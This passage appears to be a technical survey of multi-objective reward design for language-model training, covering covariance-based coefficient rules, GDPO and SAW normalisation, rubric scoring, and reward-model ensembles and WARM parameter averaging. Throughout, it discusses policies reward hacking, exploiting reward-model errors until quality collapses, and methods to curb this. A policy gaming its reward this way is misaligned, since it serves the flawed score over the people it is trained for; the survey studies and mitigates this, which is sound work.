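Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, prove this rule for covariances averaged over prompts. A criterion improves if answers with a higher combined reward also tend to score higher on that criterion, and it declines if they tend to score lower. For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into two parts:

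Cov(r_k, R) = w_k · Var(r_k) + Σ_{j≠k} w_j · Cov(r_k, r_j)

The criterion's own coefficient affects only the first part. The rest depends on the other criteria and their coefficients, and it can be negative.

Suppose the two criteria in the example above have a correlation of −0.5, as correctness and brevity might if careful answers tend to be long. Their covariance is −0.5 · 2 · 0.5 = −0.5. With both coefficients still at 1,

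Cov(r₁, r₁ + r₂) = 4 − 0.5 = 3.5

Cov(r₂, r₁ + r₂) = −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25

A step with η = 0.1 raises the average of r₁ by about 0.35 and lowers the average of r₂ by about 0.025, even though r₂ has a positive coefficient. A developer who watched only the combined reward would see it rise by 0.325 and see no sign of the decline in r₂. If the first coefficient stays at 1, r₂ improves only when its own coefficient is above 2.

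Dividing each criterion's scores by their standard deviation would also fix this case. Both variances become 1 and the covariance becomes −0.5, so Cov(r₂, r₁ + r₂) is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With two normalised criteria and equal coefficients, the rule never predicts a decline, because a correlation can't be lower than −1. With three, the rule predicts a decline in one criterion if, for example, it has a correlation of −0.6 with each of the others, because its covariance with the sum is then 1 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2. Adding a near-duplicate of an existing criterion can therefore turn improvement on another criterion into decline.

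The covariances also change during training because they depend on the policy's current answers. Lu and Jiang point out that a criterion can therefore improve early and decline later.

### Interference and a remedy based on covariance

Lu and Jiang call it cross-objective interference when training improves some criteria while others get worse. They trained three Qwen models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems from Math500. Simple rules scored each answer 0 or 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They compared seven existing ways to combine the criteria, including a plain sum, and each showed interference on at least one model. Interference occurred even where the criteria's gradients did not conflict by the usual definitions. One model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, could improve on all the criteria under the same training procedures that caused interference in the other two.

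Their remedy, Covariance Targeted Weight Adaptation (CTWA), applies the rule directly. At each step it measures the covariance between each criterion's score and the advantage that training actually uses, and keeps a moving average c_k. If this average is below a target c*_k, the method raises the criterion's coefficient:

log w_k ← log w_k + (step size) · max(0, c*_k − c_k)

The coefficients started nearly equal, and the targets were 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 each for conciseness and clarity. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the coefficient for accuracy grew fastest and all three covariances stayed positive. The trained model kept the highest accuracy of any method and was also fairly concise and clear. On the other two models, a Lagrangian method reached slightly higher accuracy by the end but did worse on conciseness and clarity.

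These results support the rule as a diagnosis, although they cover only small models and one mathematics dataset. The rule is also only a first-order approximation. Algorithms such as GRPO clip their updates, ignoring the part of the training signal that would change the policy too much at once. Lu and Jiang show that the rule still holds if clipping removes only a little of the signal. CTWA still requires someone to set priorities, in this case by choosing targets of 0.15 for accuracy and 0.08 for the rest. Lu and Jiang give the higher target as one reason why accuracy's coefficient grew faster.

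### Normalising the sum or each criterion

Developers who use GRPO with several criteria usually add the scores first and then let the algorithm normalise the totals within each group. This rescales the total but doesn't change each criterion's share of its variance. In the example with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, the first criterion would still contribute 94% of the variance.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, criticise this procedure for a different reason. In their example, the policy gives two answers to a prompt and each answer can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are exactly the same, even though the better answer now meets both criteria instead of one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1. The version used in the earlier GRPO example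 would give −1 and +1 in both cases.)

Their method, GDPO, normalises each criterion's scores within the group before adding them. When the totals are 0 and 1, the answers differ on only one criterion, so their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. When the totals are 0 and 2, the answers differ on both, so the advantages are −1.41 and +1.41. A further normalisation over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add criteria. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation would also separate the two cases, but a model trained this way on tool calling never learned the required output format.

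Another of their examples fails when the two coefficients are equal. Three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so each totals 1. Liu and colleagues say that GDPO gives these answers non-zero advantages. But each answer's second score is 1 minus its first, so its two normalised scores are equal and opposite and add up to zero.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRLa*, extend the criticism to continuous scores. They trained models to caption images and scored the captions for precision, coverage and language. They prove that if GRPO adds the scores first, an answer's scores affect its advantage only through their total, so GRPO can't distinguish between different combinations with the same total. They treat this as a loss of information, but a weighted sum is supposed to count equal totals equally, and a developer who meant the coefficients would want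 it to.

GDPO's more important effect is to change how much each criterion counts. Dividing by σ_k, the standard deviation of criterion k within the group, gives the raw score an effective coefficient of w_k / σ_k. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are correct and 15 of 16 are short, with one point for each quality. The standard deviations are 0.43 and 0.24, so the effective coefficients are 2.3 for correctness and 4.1 for brevity. A correct but long answer would tie with a short but wrong one under the raw sum, but under GDPO the short, wrong answer scores higher. The ratio between the coefficients also varies from prompt to prompt. If only one of the 16 answers were correct and half were short, the coefficients would be 4.1 for correctness and 2.0 for brevity.

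### How well per-criterion normalisation works

Liu and colleagues trained three models on competition mathematics, giving one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, with the share of answers over the limit in brackets.

| | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
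| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Both methods made the answers much shorter, but GDPO lost less accuracy. Across five benchmarks and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and tied in one. These results are good, but they don't support the claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO.

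In tool-calling results averaged over five training runs, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 39.2% to 40.9% for one with 3 billion. On programming problems with two rewards, for passing tests and for staying within the length limit, it improved the pass rate by 1.1 to 3.3 points on four test sets. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO had about the same pass rate as GRPO, but less of its code had bugs. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result on a later version of the tool-calling benchmark, with GDPO 1.3 points ahead of GRPO for a 1.5B model but 0.7 points behind for a 3B one.

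Normalising each criterion did not make coefficients a reliable control either. On the 7B model, Liu and colleagues kept the correctness coefficient at 1 and lowered the length coefficient. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers moved by at most 1.3 points under either method, and it didn't consistently rise as the coefficient fell. The share clearly increased only at 0.25. The covariance rule suggests an explanation. Staying under 4,000 tokens is easy, and in the plotted runs with equal coefficients, the smallest model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps. A lower coefficient slows this down, but as long as the covariance stays positive, a long enough run will still get most answers under the limit. Coefficients had a more predictable effect when Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, but the total reward was then no longer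 a weighted sum of the original scores.

### Unequal gains in rubric scoring

Many developers score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model judge checks one by one. They often average the results with equal coefficients. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal coefficients don't make the criteria count equally. In its set-up, the judge outputs yes or no for whether an answer meets a criterion, and the score is log P(yes) − log P(no). A judge may be far more confident about some criteria than about others. The paper defines a criterion's gain, Δ_k, as its average score among answers that really meet the criterion minus its average among those that don't. Meeting criterion k then raises the expected reward by w_k · Δ_k, where w_k is the criterion's coefficient.

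If the gains are 30 for "mentions the maximum dose" and 10 for "advises seeing a doctor", meeting the dose criterion counts three times as much, even if the two coefficients are equal. Differences this large are realistic. When Fan and colleagues used Mistral-7B as the judge on PointRubric, a dataset that records which criteria each answer meets, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

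One remedy is to shift and rescale each criterion's scores so that answers average 1 if they meet the criterion and 0 if they don't, but this can make the rankings worse because it also magnifies errors. When Fan and colleagues tried it with the true labels, which a developer would not normally have, the share of PointRubric's groups of answers that the rewards put in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. If two criteria have gains of 30 and 5 and the judge's scores fluctuate by 5 on both, rescaling turns the fluctuations into 0.17 and 1, so the judge's least informative criterion becomes the noisiest part of the sum. Normalising by the standard deviation carries a similar risk when nearly all the variation in a criterion is noise.

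Fan and colleagues divide the reward gap between two answers into three parts. The first reflects how many more criteria the better answer meets, the second unequal gains, and the third the judge's errors. Unequal gains help when the better answer meets the high-gain criteria and hurt when the worse answer does. With Mistral as the judge, the raw scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly in the first case and 86.4% in the second.

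Their remedy limits extreme scores but doesn't equalise the gains. For each prompt, it pools the scores of all answers on all criteria and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that puts scores as close as possible to their cluster's median. It then clips every score to the interval between the two medians. Suppose answer A scores 8, 8 and −8 on three criteria, so it seems to meet two of them, while answer B scores −8, −8 and 30, so it seems to meet only one. The raw totals are 8 for A and 14 for B, so B wins because of one very confident judgement. The cluster medians are −8 and 8, so clipping reduces the 30 to 8. B's total falls to −8 while A's stays at 8, and A wins.

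| Groups in exactly the right order | Raw scores | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|
| PointRubric, Mistral-7B as judge | 75.3% | 77.2% |
| PointRubric, Qwen3.6-27B as judge | 84.9% | 85.4% |
| RubricHub-6, Mistral-7B as judge | 14.9% | 16.1% |
| RubricHub-6, Qwen3.6-27B as judge | 37.0% | 42.1% |

These gains are mostly small, and switching to the better judge helped much more than clipping did. The PointRubric results in the table are for its training split. On the test split, clipping improved Mistral's result from 75.8% to 80.2% but lowered Qwen's from 81.6% to 81.0%. Clipping made a larger difference when the scores were used as training rewards. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on each kind of reward, then used a separate critic model to score its writing from 10 to 100. The score was 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on raw scores and 52.2 after training on clipped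 ones, averaged over three runs.

The importance coefficients supplied with PointRubric made the rankings worse than equal coefficients did in four of ten settings and better in four. But these tests define the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer meets, so every criterion counts equally. They therefore can't show whether the supplied coefficients reflect which answers are better.

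### Adjusting coefficients during training

Because spreads and covariances change as the policy learns, several groups adjust the coefficients during training. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two methods in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* and test both on mathematics using Qwen3-8B, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity.

One method keeps the developer's coefficients but multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest version of the policy reaches a combination of scores that no earlier version equalled or beat on every criterion. This changes the size of the training step but not the ratio between the criteria. Under standard GRPO it should have no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor. The GRPO results were indeed mixed. Accuracy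 rose from 83.2% to 85.0% with coefficients that favoured accuracy and fell from 83.2% to 82.5% with equal ones. Under REINFORCE, an older algorithm where the factor can matter, the method did better on all three criteria with two sets of coefficients but lost accuracy and clarity with equal ones.

The other method does change the ratios. Let g_k be the gradient for criterion k, which is the direction in parameter space that improves this criterion fastest. The update is

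w_k ← w_k · exp(s · I_k), with I_k = g_k · (g₁ + … + g_K)

where s is a step size, and the method then rescales the coefficients to add up to 1. The influence I_k is large when the criterion's own gradient is large and when improving it also helps the others. Starting from equal values, the coefficient for conciseness soon fell to about 0.2 and the one for accuracy kept growing. Lu and colleagues report these averages for GRPO, taken over the best compromises that each run found:

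| Coefficients | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring conciseness and clarity | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted by gradients | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |

The adjusted coefficients look clearly better here, but much of the advantage in the table may depend on the training settings. In the experiments for the researchers' other method, which used different settings, fixed coefficients favouring conciseness and clarity achieved almost the same result, with 83.7% accuracy, 650 tokens and a clarity of 0.970. Lu and Jiang later included this gradient method in their comparison, and on one of their models it quickly lost accuracy while gaining conciseness and clarity. I_k measures how much criterion k would gain from a step that improves the unweighted sum. The gradient method therefore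 favours criteria that already gain from such a step, while CTWA raises the coefficients of those that gain too little.

Computing a separate gradient for each criterion is expensive. He and colleagues measured 180 seconds per training step with gradient-based coefficients and 69 seconds without them, for a 1.5B model with two criteria. Their own method, SAW, needs only the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of each criterion's scores in the batch. It sets

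w_k = CV_k / (CV_1 + … + CV_K), with CV_k = σ_k / μ_k

and adds less than 3% to the training time. CV is the coefficient of variation. The idea is that a criterion on which all answers already score high has little left to teach, and its remaining fluctuations are mostly noise. GDPO makes this noise worse. In one of He and colleagues' examples, fluctuations of 0.05 in a nearly mastered criterion become normalised scores of 1.41, almost as large as the real differences on the other criterion. SAW can multiply GDPO's normalised scores by its coefficients to reduce them again.

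The effects were small but mostly positive. On tool calling, SAW raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for a 1.5B model and from 36.3% to 36.4% for a 3B model. It raised GDPO's accuracy by 0.2 and 1.0 points, respectively. On summaries, which a language model scored out of 20 for quality and conciseness, SAW raised GRPO's score from 18.2 to 18.8 and GDPO's from 18.8 to 19.1. He and colleagues averaged over repeated evaluations, but the smallest differences could still come from chance variation between training runs. They tested only two criteria at a time.

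SAW's formula strongly favours criteria that the policy rarely meets. For a reward of 0 or 1 that a share p of answers earn, CV is √((1 − p)/p). If 90% of answers earn one reward and 10% earn another, the CVs are 0.33 and 3, so the rarer reward gets 90% of the total coefficient. The formula also requires scores with a meaningful zero. If Bradley–Terry scores have a mean and standard deviation of 1, adding 9 to all of them changes no comparison but reduces CV from 1 to 0.1. He et al. acknowledge that shifting the scores changes the result and suggest further work on learned reward models.

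### How much each criterion ought to count

Normalisation makes coefficients comparable, but it can't determine what they should be. Equal coefficients on normalised scores mean that one standard deviation of safety counts as much as one standard deviation of brevity, and nothing about safety or brevity makes this the right weighting. Under GDPO, a dangerous answer loses 4.1 points relative to a safe one if it is the only dangerous answer among 16, but only 2.0 points if half of them are dangerous, even though a reader who follows the advice would suffer the same harm in both cases.

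The methods that automatically adjust coefficients do so according to how hard a criterion is to learn or how much its scores still vary, neither of which measures how important the criterion is. He and colleagues therefore provide a separate multiplier for each criterion's priority, which the developer sets by hand. Ye and colleagues likewise let the developer choose the coefficients on their normalised scores.

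A developer can make this choice more concrete by stating it in natural units, such as how many extra words they would accept for one fewer error in a hundred answers, and then converting that into coefficients for the scale of the scores. With GDPO, they would have to redo the conversion for every group of answers, because the standard deviations change. They could instead fit the coefficients to overall comparisons, as ArmoRM does with its gate, which leaves the choice to the annotators.

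## What does averaging the parameters of several reward models achieve?

Normalisation and coefficients determine how much each score counts, but they don't make any of the scores more accurate. If a developer trains several reward models on the same comparisons, the models' errors will differ somewhat, so combining the models should cancel part of the error. The developer can do this with a prediction ensemble, which averages the models' scores, or with weight averaging, which averages their parameters.

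### Prediction ensembles

How much an ensemble can help depends on how similar the errors are. If each of M models has an error with variance s², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the error of the average score has variance

s² · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

With ρ = 0.5, averaging two models reduces the variance to 75% of a single model's, averaging six reduces it to 58%, and averaging ten reduces it to 55%. Adding more models cannot bring it below 50%, because averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs between models.

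Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles on language models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training comparisons in place of human judges. Coste and colleagues trained five much smaller reward models on these labels. The five models differed only in their random seed, which changed the initial output layer and the order of the data. In one version of the experiment, the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels to mimic how often people disagree about which answer is better.

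They combined the five scores in three ways: by taking the mean, by taking the lowest score, and by taking the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores. Suppose the five models give one answer 3, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and another answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. Both means are 3. The lowest scores are 3 and 2, and with λ = 0.5 the third rule gives 3 and 1, because the second answer's scores have a variance of 4. The second and third rules therefore penalise an answer that only one model rates highly, while the mean still lets the policy profit from that model's mistake. (Both rules need models with a common scale, which Bradley–Terry training doesn't guarantee.)

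In best-of-N selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, all three rules beat the average single model, by around 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, selecting by the mean eventually made the answers worse, as scored by the large model, but the other two rules did not. In PPO training, those two rules prevented reward hacking when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably reduced the quality of the final policy.

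Eisenstein and co-authors studied ensembles at about the same time in *Helping or Herding?*, whose subtitle says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) cites their paper for the observation that plain averaging often does about as well as rules that take disagreement into account. The case for the more cautious rules is therefore less clear than Coste and colleagues' results suggest.

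The main drawback of an ensemble is the memory and compute it needs. With five reward models, a developer has to keep all five in memory during reinforcement learning and run each of them on every answer. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes a design that needs less of both, in which each member has its own linear layer on top of one shared language model. But members that share an internal state will probably share more of their errors, which limits how much error averaging can cancel.

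### How WARM works

WARM, short for Weight Averaged Reward Models, averages the parameters of several reward models instead of their scores, so only one model has to be stored and run. Ramé and colleagues start from one pre-trained language model that has also been trained to imitate good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They add a linear output layer and first train only that layer. This step, called linear probing, gives every later training run the same reasonable output layer to start from. A random output layer would cause large and fairly arbitrary changes in the rest of the network at the start of training.

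Next they train several reward models on the same comparisons. Each run uses a different data order, and the learning rate and dropout rate (the share of the network that training randomly switches off at each step) vary slightly between runs. The runs can also start from different checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in supervised fine-tuning. Ramé and colleagues call this Baklava, and used checkpoints from after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps.

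The final step averages the M networks number by number:

φ_WARM = (φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M) / M

where φ_i is the full list of parameters of model i. If a certain parameter is 0.31, 0.35 and 0.30 in three models, it is 0.32 in the averaged one. Training costs as much as it does for an ensemble of M models, since both need M runs. Afterwards, however, the averaged network takes as much memory and time as a single reward model, however large M is.

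### Linear mode connectivity

It isn't obvious that the averaged network should work at all. Take a tiny network with two hidden units and the output

a₁ · max(0, b₁x) + a₂ · max(0, b₂x)

With a₁ = b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = −1, this network returns its input x, so 3 gives 3 and −3 gives −3. A second network with the two units swapped, so that a₁ = b₁ = −1 and a₂ = b₂ = 1, computes the same function. But averaging the two networks sets all four parameters to 0, and the resulting network returns 0 for every input. Large networks have a vast number of such rearrangements, so the average of two good networks can easily be useless.

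Averaging works when the networks have a property called linear mode connectivity. For reward models, Ramé and colleagues define it through accuracy on pairs of answers. For every λ between 0 and 1,

Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ) · Acc(φ₁) + λ · Acc(φ₂)

Under this condition, every network on the straight line between two models' parameters must be at least as accurate as the corresponding weighted average of the two models' accuracies. If the models are right on 75% and 77% of pairs, the network halfway between them must be right on at least 76%. The averaged network doesn't have to beat the better model, although in practice it often does.

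Earlier research on image classifiers, which Ramé and colleagues cite, found that the property holds for networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model. It fails for networks trained from scratch, even if they start from the same random parameters. Early in training from scratch, the units have no settled roles, so small differences in data order can send two runs towards different solutions. Pre-training settles most of these roles before the runs separate, and a short fine-tuning changes them only a little. The networks therefore stay in one region of parameter space where the points between them also perform well.

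The runs still have to differ, because near-identical models make nearly the same errors, which averaging does not cancel. Ramé and colleagues tried averaging checkpoints from a single reward-model run, which would avoid the need for other runs, but gained less. Late checkpoints were too similar to each other, and early ones were not accurate enough. Developers do average checkpoints from a single run in other stages of training. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints of pre-training, with more influence given to later ones, which produced a better model than any of the six. However, that was a base language model, not a reward model whose errors a policy could learn to exploit.

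### Why the averaged network resembles an ensemble

For networks that are close together, the averaged network's score is nearly the average of the original scores. Let φ̄ be the averaged parameters and d_i = φ_i − φ̄ the distance of model i from them. If the distances are small, the score of model i on a given answer is approximately

r(φ_i) ≈ r(φ̄) + d_i · ∇r(φ̄)

where ∇r(φ̄) shows how the score changes with each parameter. The distances add up to zero by the definition of an average, so the last term disappears when one averages over all models. The mean of the scores is then about equal to r(φ̄), the score of the averaged network. Ramé and colleagues found that the two methods indeed had similar accuracy on reward models trained with clean labels. *Merge and Guide* (2025) reports a similar match for models trained on different criteria.

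The averaged network approximates the ensemble less well as the models' parameters become more different. Suppose a score is the product of two parameters, one in an early layer that detects a feature of the answer and one in the output layer that rewards it. If both parameters are 1 in one model and 0 in the other, the models' scores are 1 and 0, and the ensemble's score is their mean, 0.5. In the averaged network both parameters are 0.5, so the score is 0.25. A feature that only one of the two models has learned therefore counts half as much in the averaged network as in the ensemble.

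### Counting a feature by p or by p²

Ramé and colleagues generalise this observation in a simplified model of a reward network. An answer contains several features, and each run either learns to detect a given feature or doesn't. Write f_ij = 1 if run i learns feature j and f_ij = 0 otherwise, and let p_j be the probability that a run learns it. The output layer rewards exactly the features that the run has learned. If s_j is the evidence that feature j provides about which label is right, the score from run i is

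r_i = Σ_j f_ij · f_ij · s_j

The first f_ij comes from the part of the network that detects features and the second from the output layer. Since f_ij is either 0 or 1, its square is the same as f_ij itself. An ensemble averages the scores r_i, so over many runs it multiplies s_j by the average of f_ij, which is p_j:

ensemble: Σ_j p_j · s_j

Averaging parameters instead replaces each of the two factors by its own average before multiplying them. Both averages are p_j, so the result is

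averaged network: Σ_j p_j² · s_j

Suppose one feature has p = 0.9 and another has p = 0.1, with equal evidence from both. The ensemble weights them 0.9 to 0.1, or 9:1. The averaged network weights them 0.81 to 0.01, or 81:1. Ramé and colleagues add that similar assumptions for a network with L layers would give a weight of p^L, so with three layers the ratio would be 729:1.

They suggest this is how averaging could help with wrong labels. A network can fit a wrong label only by memorising something peculiar to that example, and different runs tend to memorise different details. Features useful on many examples are more likely to appear in every run, so squaring the probabilities reduces the influence of memorised details.

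The derivation relies on strong assumptions. The features have to be orthogonal, so that evidence for one never affects another, and each answer has to be a plain collection of features with little noise. Each run must learn a feature completely or not at all. The output layer must be the best possible one for the features learned, which Lin and co-authors had proved for unlimited training data. Finally, the number of runs must be very large. With M independent runs, the expected factor for a feature in the averaged network is

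p² + p(1 − p)/M

For M = 6, this is 0.825 for the common feature and 0.025 for the rare one, a ratio of 33:1. For M = 2, the ratio is about 16:1. The averaged network still favours the common feature more than the ensemble does, but a handful of models won't reach the 81:1 limit.

The formula also applies equally to true and false features. If only one run in ten learns to notice a subtle factual error in a summary, that ability has a weight of 0.1 in the ensemble and 0.01 in the averaged network. *UMM-RM* (2025), which describes a reward model made by merging several specialised parts of one network, likewise warns that merging may reduce variance but increase bias.

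### The experiments on summaries

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on short summaries of Reddit posts. Their training data consisted of pairs of summaries written by versions of GPT-3, which a large language model, PaLM-L, compared and labelled. According to Ramé's slides on *WARM*, the reward models had about 1 billion parameters, the policy 8 billion and the labeller 340 billion. To measure accuracy on unfamiliar answers, the researchers also collected 92,000 pairs of summaries from a different family of models, some of which had gone through reinforcement learning.

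In one experiment, 25% of the training labels were flipped, and two reward models were compared with their ensemble and with a network made by averaging their parameters. The averaged network matched the flipped labels less often than the ensemble did, as the derivation predicts. It was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs. It was as accurate or slightly more accurate on held-out pairs from the same source, and more accurate on the unfamiliar summaries.

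These differences were small. In the main example, all the accuracies on unfamiliar summaries were between roughly 71% and 72%, though Ramé and colleagues call the averaged network "far better" on them. Averaging also left most of the memorisation in place. In the same example, the models and both combinations of them agreed with between 45% and 49% of the flipped labels. Accuracy on held-out pairs was about 77%, so a model that had memorised nothing would have agreed with only about 23% of the flipped labels.

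The effect on the policy was much larger. Ramé and colleagues trained policies with a version of REINFORCE and measured quality with a control reward from a separate, larger reward model not used in training. With a single reward model, the control reward rose at first and then collapsed, as is typical of reward hacking. When they averaged more models, the control reward rose higher and collapsed later. WARM with two models also did better than an ensemble of the same two. They didn't train policies with larger ensembles because of the computing resources required, so the experiments don't compare six averaged models with an ensemble of six.

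A gain of less than one point in accuracy may matter this much because accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning searches for the answers that the reward model overrates most, and these may be rare in any test set. In one of Ramé and colleagues' best-of-N experiments, the second most accurate reward model selected better summaries than the most accurate one. Test accuracy may therefore not identify the best single model in advance, which is another reason to average several.

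In direct comparisons, the policy trained on six averaged models won 79.4% of the time against the policy trained on the best single reward model. It won 99.8% against the model before reinforcement learning, but a policy trained on a single reward model also won 98.5%. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking further but didn't raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this is because they added the most accurate models first, so the last four were the weakest. Diminishing returns would also explain it. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.5, going from six models to ten reduced the variance only from 58% to 55% of a single model's.

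The judge in these comparisons was PaLM-L, the same model that had labelled the training data. The win rates are a fair test of reward hacking in one sense, because the reward models were supposed to predict PaLM-L's judgements, but they don't establish that people would prefer the summaries. If PaLM-L is biased towards some style, the reward models can learn that bias from its labels, and the final comparison will then count the same style in the policy's favour. Ramé and colleagues rely on an earlier study in which this way of labelling agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other, but that study can't rule out a bias that grows during training.

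The 79.4% win rate also depends on when training stops. The WARM policy had trained for 3,500 steps and its opponent for 3,000. According to Ramé's slides, 3,500 steps was the best point for the WARM policy by the control reward. A developer without a larger, independent reward model would have to find the stopping point another way. Because the collapse is slower under WARM, choosing the wrong point does less harm.

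### Later tests by other groups

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared WARM with several other remedies on Gemma2-2B, a small open model. For WARM, they averaged the parameters of five reward models trained on about 33,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback with different random seeds and learning rates. They trained each policy with PPO for one pass through the prompts. DeepSeek-V3, a language model from a different developer, then judged the answers on the benchmarks AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval win rates here are measured against the model before reinforcement learning and corrected for length.

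| Reward used in training | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Single model, unchanged score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| ODIN's quality output | 0.0% | 1.4 |
| WARM, five models | 60.7% | 4.7 |
| Single model, rescaled between lowest and highest score so far | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Single model, PAR | 70.8% | 5.1 |

PAR, Fu and colleagues' method, replaces the score r with σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the score of a reference answer. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new answer is preferred to the reference. Once an answer scores well above the reference, the policy gains little reward from raising the score further.

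WARM prevented the collapse in this test, which supports the original finding with a different model, dataset and judge. But two simple changes to a single model's score did better, and they required one reward model instead of five. The 0.1% result for the unchanged score also makes every successful remedy look better than it would in ordinary practice. The KL penalty was only 0.005, and Fu and colleagues found in a separate test that a stronger penalty reduced reward hacking. They also compared the policies after a full pass, when the baseline had collapsed, although an earlier checkpoint would have been better. A developer could combine WARM with PAR, since WARM changes the network and PAR changes its output, but their comparison doesn't include that combination.

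Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested averaging reward models from successive rounds of training. In each of four rounds, they collected new comparisons of the latest policy's answers and trained a new reward model on them. They then rewarded the policy with the latest reward model alone, with an ensemble of all the reward models so far, or with the average of their parameters. They used a much larger reward model to measure quality. Averaging and the ensemble performed about equally well, and neither clearly beat the latest model alone. Training one reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best.

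This result doesn't directly contradict Ramé and colleagues, because Wolf and colleagues averaged models trained on different data. The models from early rounds had never seen answers like those of the later policies, so including them may have diluted the better model. The reward models also had only 70 million parameters in the main comparison and started with random output layers. Ramé and colleagues report that averaging matches or beats an ensemble except when the runs skip linear probing. With reward models of 160 million parameters, ensembles did considerably better and came close to matching a model trained on all the data.

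Still, the experiment suggests that a developer who has the original comparisons could start by training a single model on all of them, which would take fewer resources than averaging models from successive rounds. In WARM, every run already uses the full dataset.

### Errors that every run shares

Runs with different random seeds or learning rates still learn from the same labels. If annotators tended to choose longer summaries, every run is likely to learn that length is good. Ramé and colleagues give this example and expect WARM to reproduce the tendency. In their simplified model, such a feature has p = 1, so p² is also 1, and neither an ensemble nor an averaged network reduces its effect.

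The formula also implies that averaging can strengthen a shared bias relative to features that only some runs learn. Suppose every run learns to reward length, but only half learn to detect when a summary leaves out the main point. With equal evidence from both features, the ensemble gives length twice the weight of completeness, and the averaged network gives it four times the weight. No experiment described here isolates this effect, and real features are rarely all-or-nothing, but the effect follows from the same reasoning that explains why averaging helps with random labelling mistakes.

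Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, found that WARM did not stop a bias in preference data from growing during training. A developer who knows about a bias therefore has to deal with it in the data or in the design of the reward model. Ramé and colleagues suggest averaging models trained on labels from different groups of annotators, whose biases might differ. An ensemble allows more variety than parameter averaging, because it can include models with different architectures and pre-training, whose parameters don't correspond to each other and so can't be averaged.

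### Disagreement as a warning

An averaged network also doesn't show how uncertain its score is. In the earlier example, all five models gave one answer a 3, while four gave another answer a 2 and the fifth gave it a 7. If the networks' parameters are close together, the averaged network scores both answers at about 3. The developer no longer has the lowest score or the variance, and so can't use the two rules that worked best for Coste and colleagues when some labels were wrong. The developer also can't pick out the answers on which the models disagree and have people check them.

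Disagreement among the reward models is only a partial warning, because models that share a bias will give similar scores to the answers it affects. Still, a developer can measure some of it with little extra compute. WARM already requires training the individual reward models, so a developer who saves them can run them on a small sample of the policy's answers during its training. With six models, checking one answer in a hundred would add about 6% to the compute used for scoring, whereas running all six on every answer would multiply it by six.

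## Can averaging parameters trade one criterion against another?

In their WARM experiments, Ramé and colleagues averaged reward models that had all learned from the same preferences, so the purpose of averaging was to cancel errors. They propose, but did not test, averaging models of different criteria or different groups of labellers in unequal proportions. A developer with one reward model for correctness and another for brevity could use those proportions to set how much each criterion counts.

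### Merging reward models for different criteria

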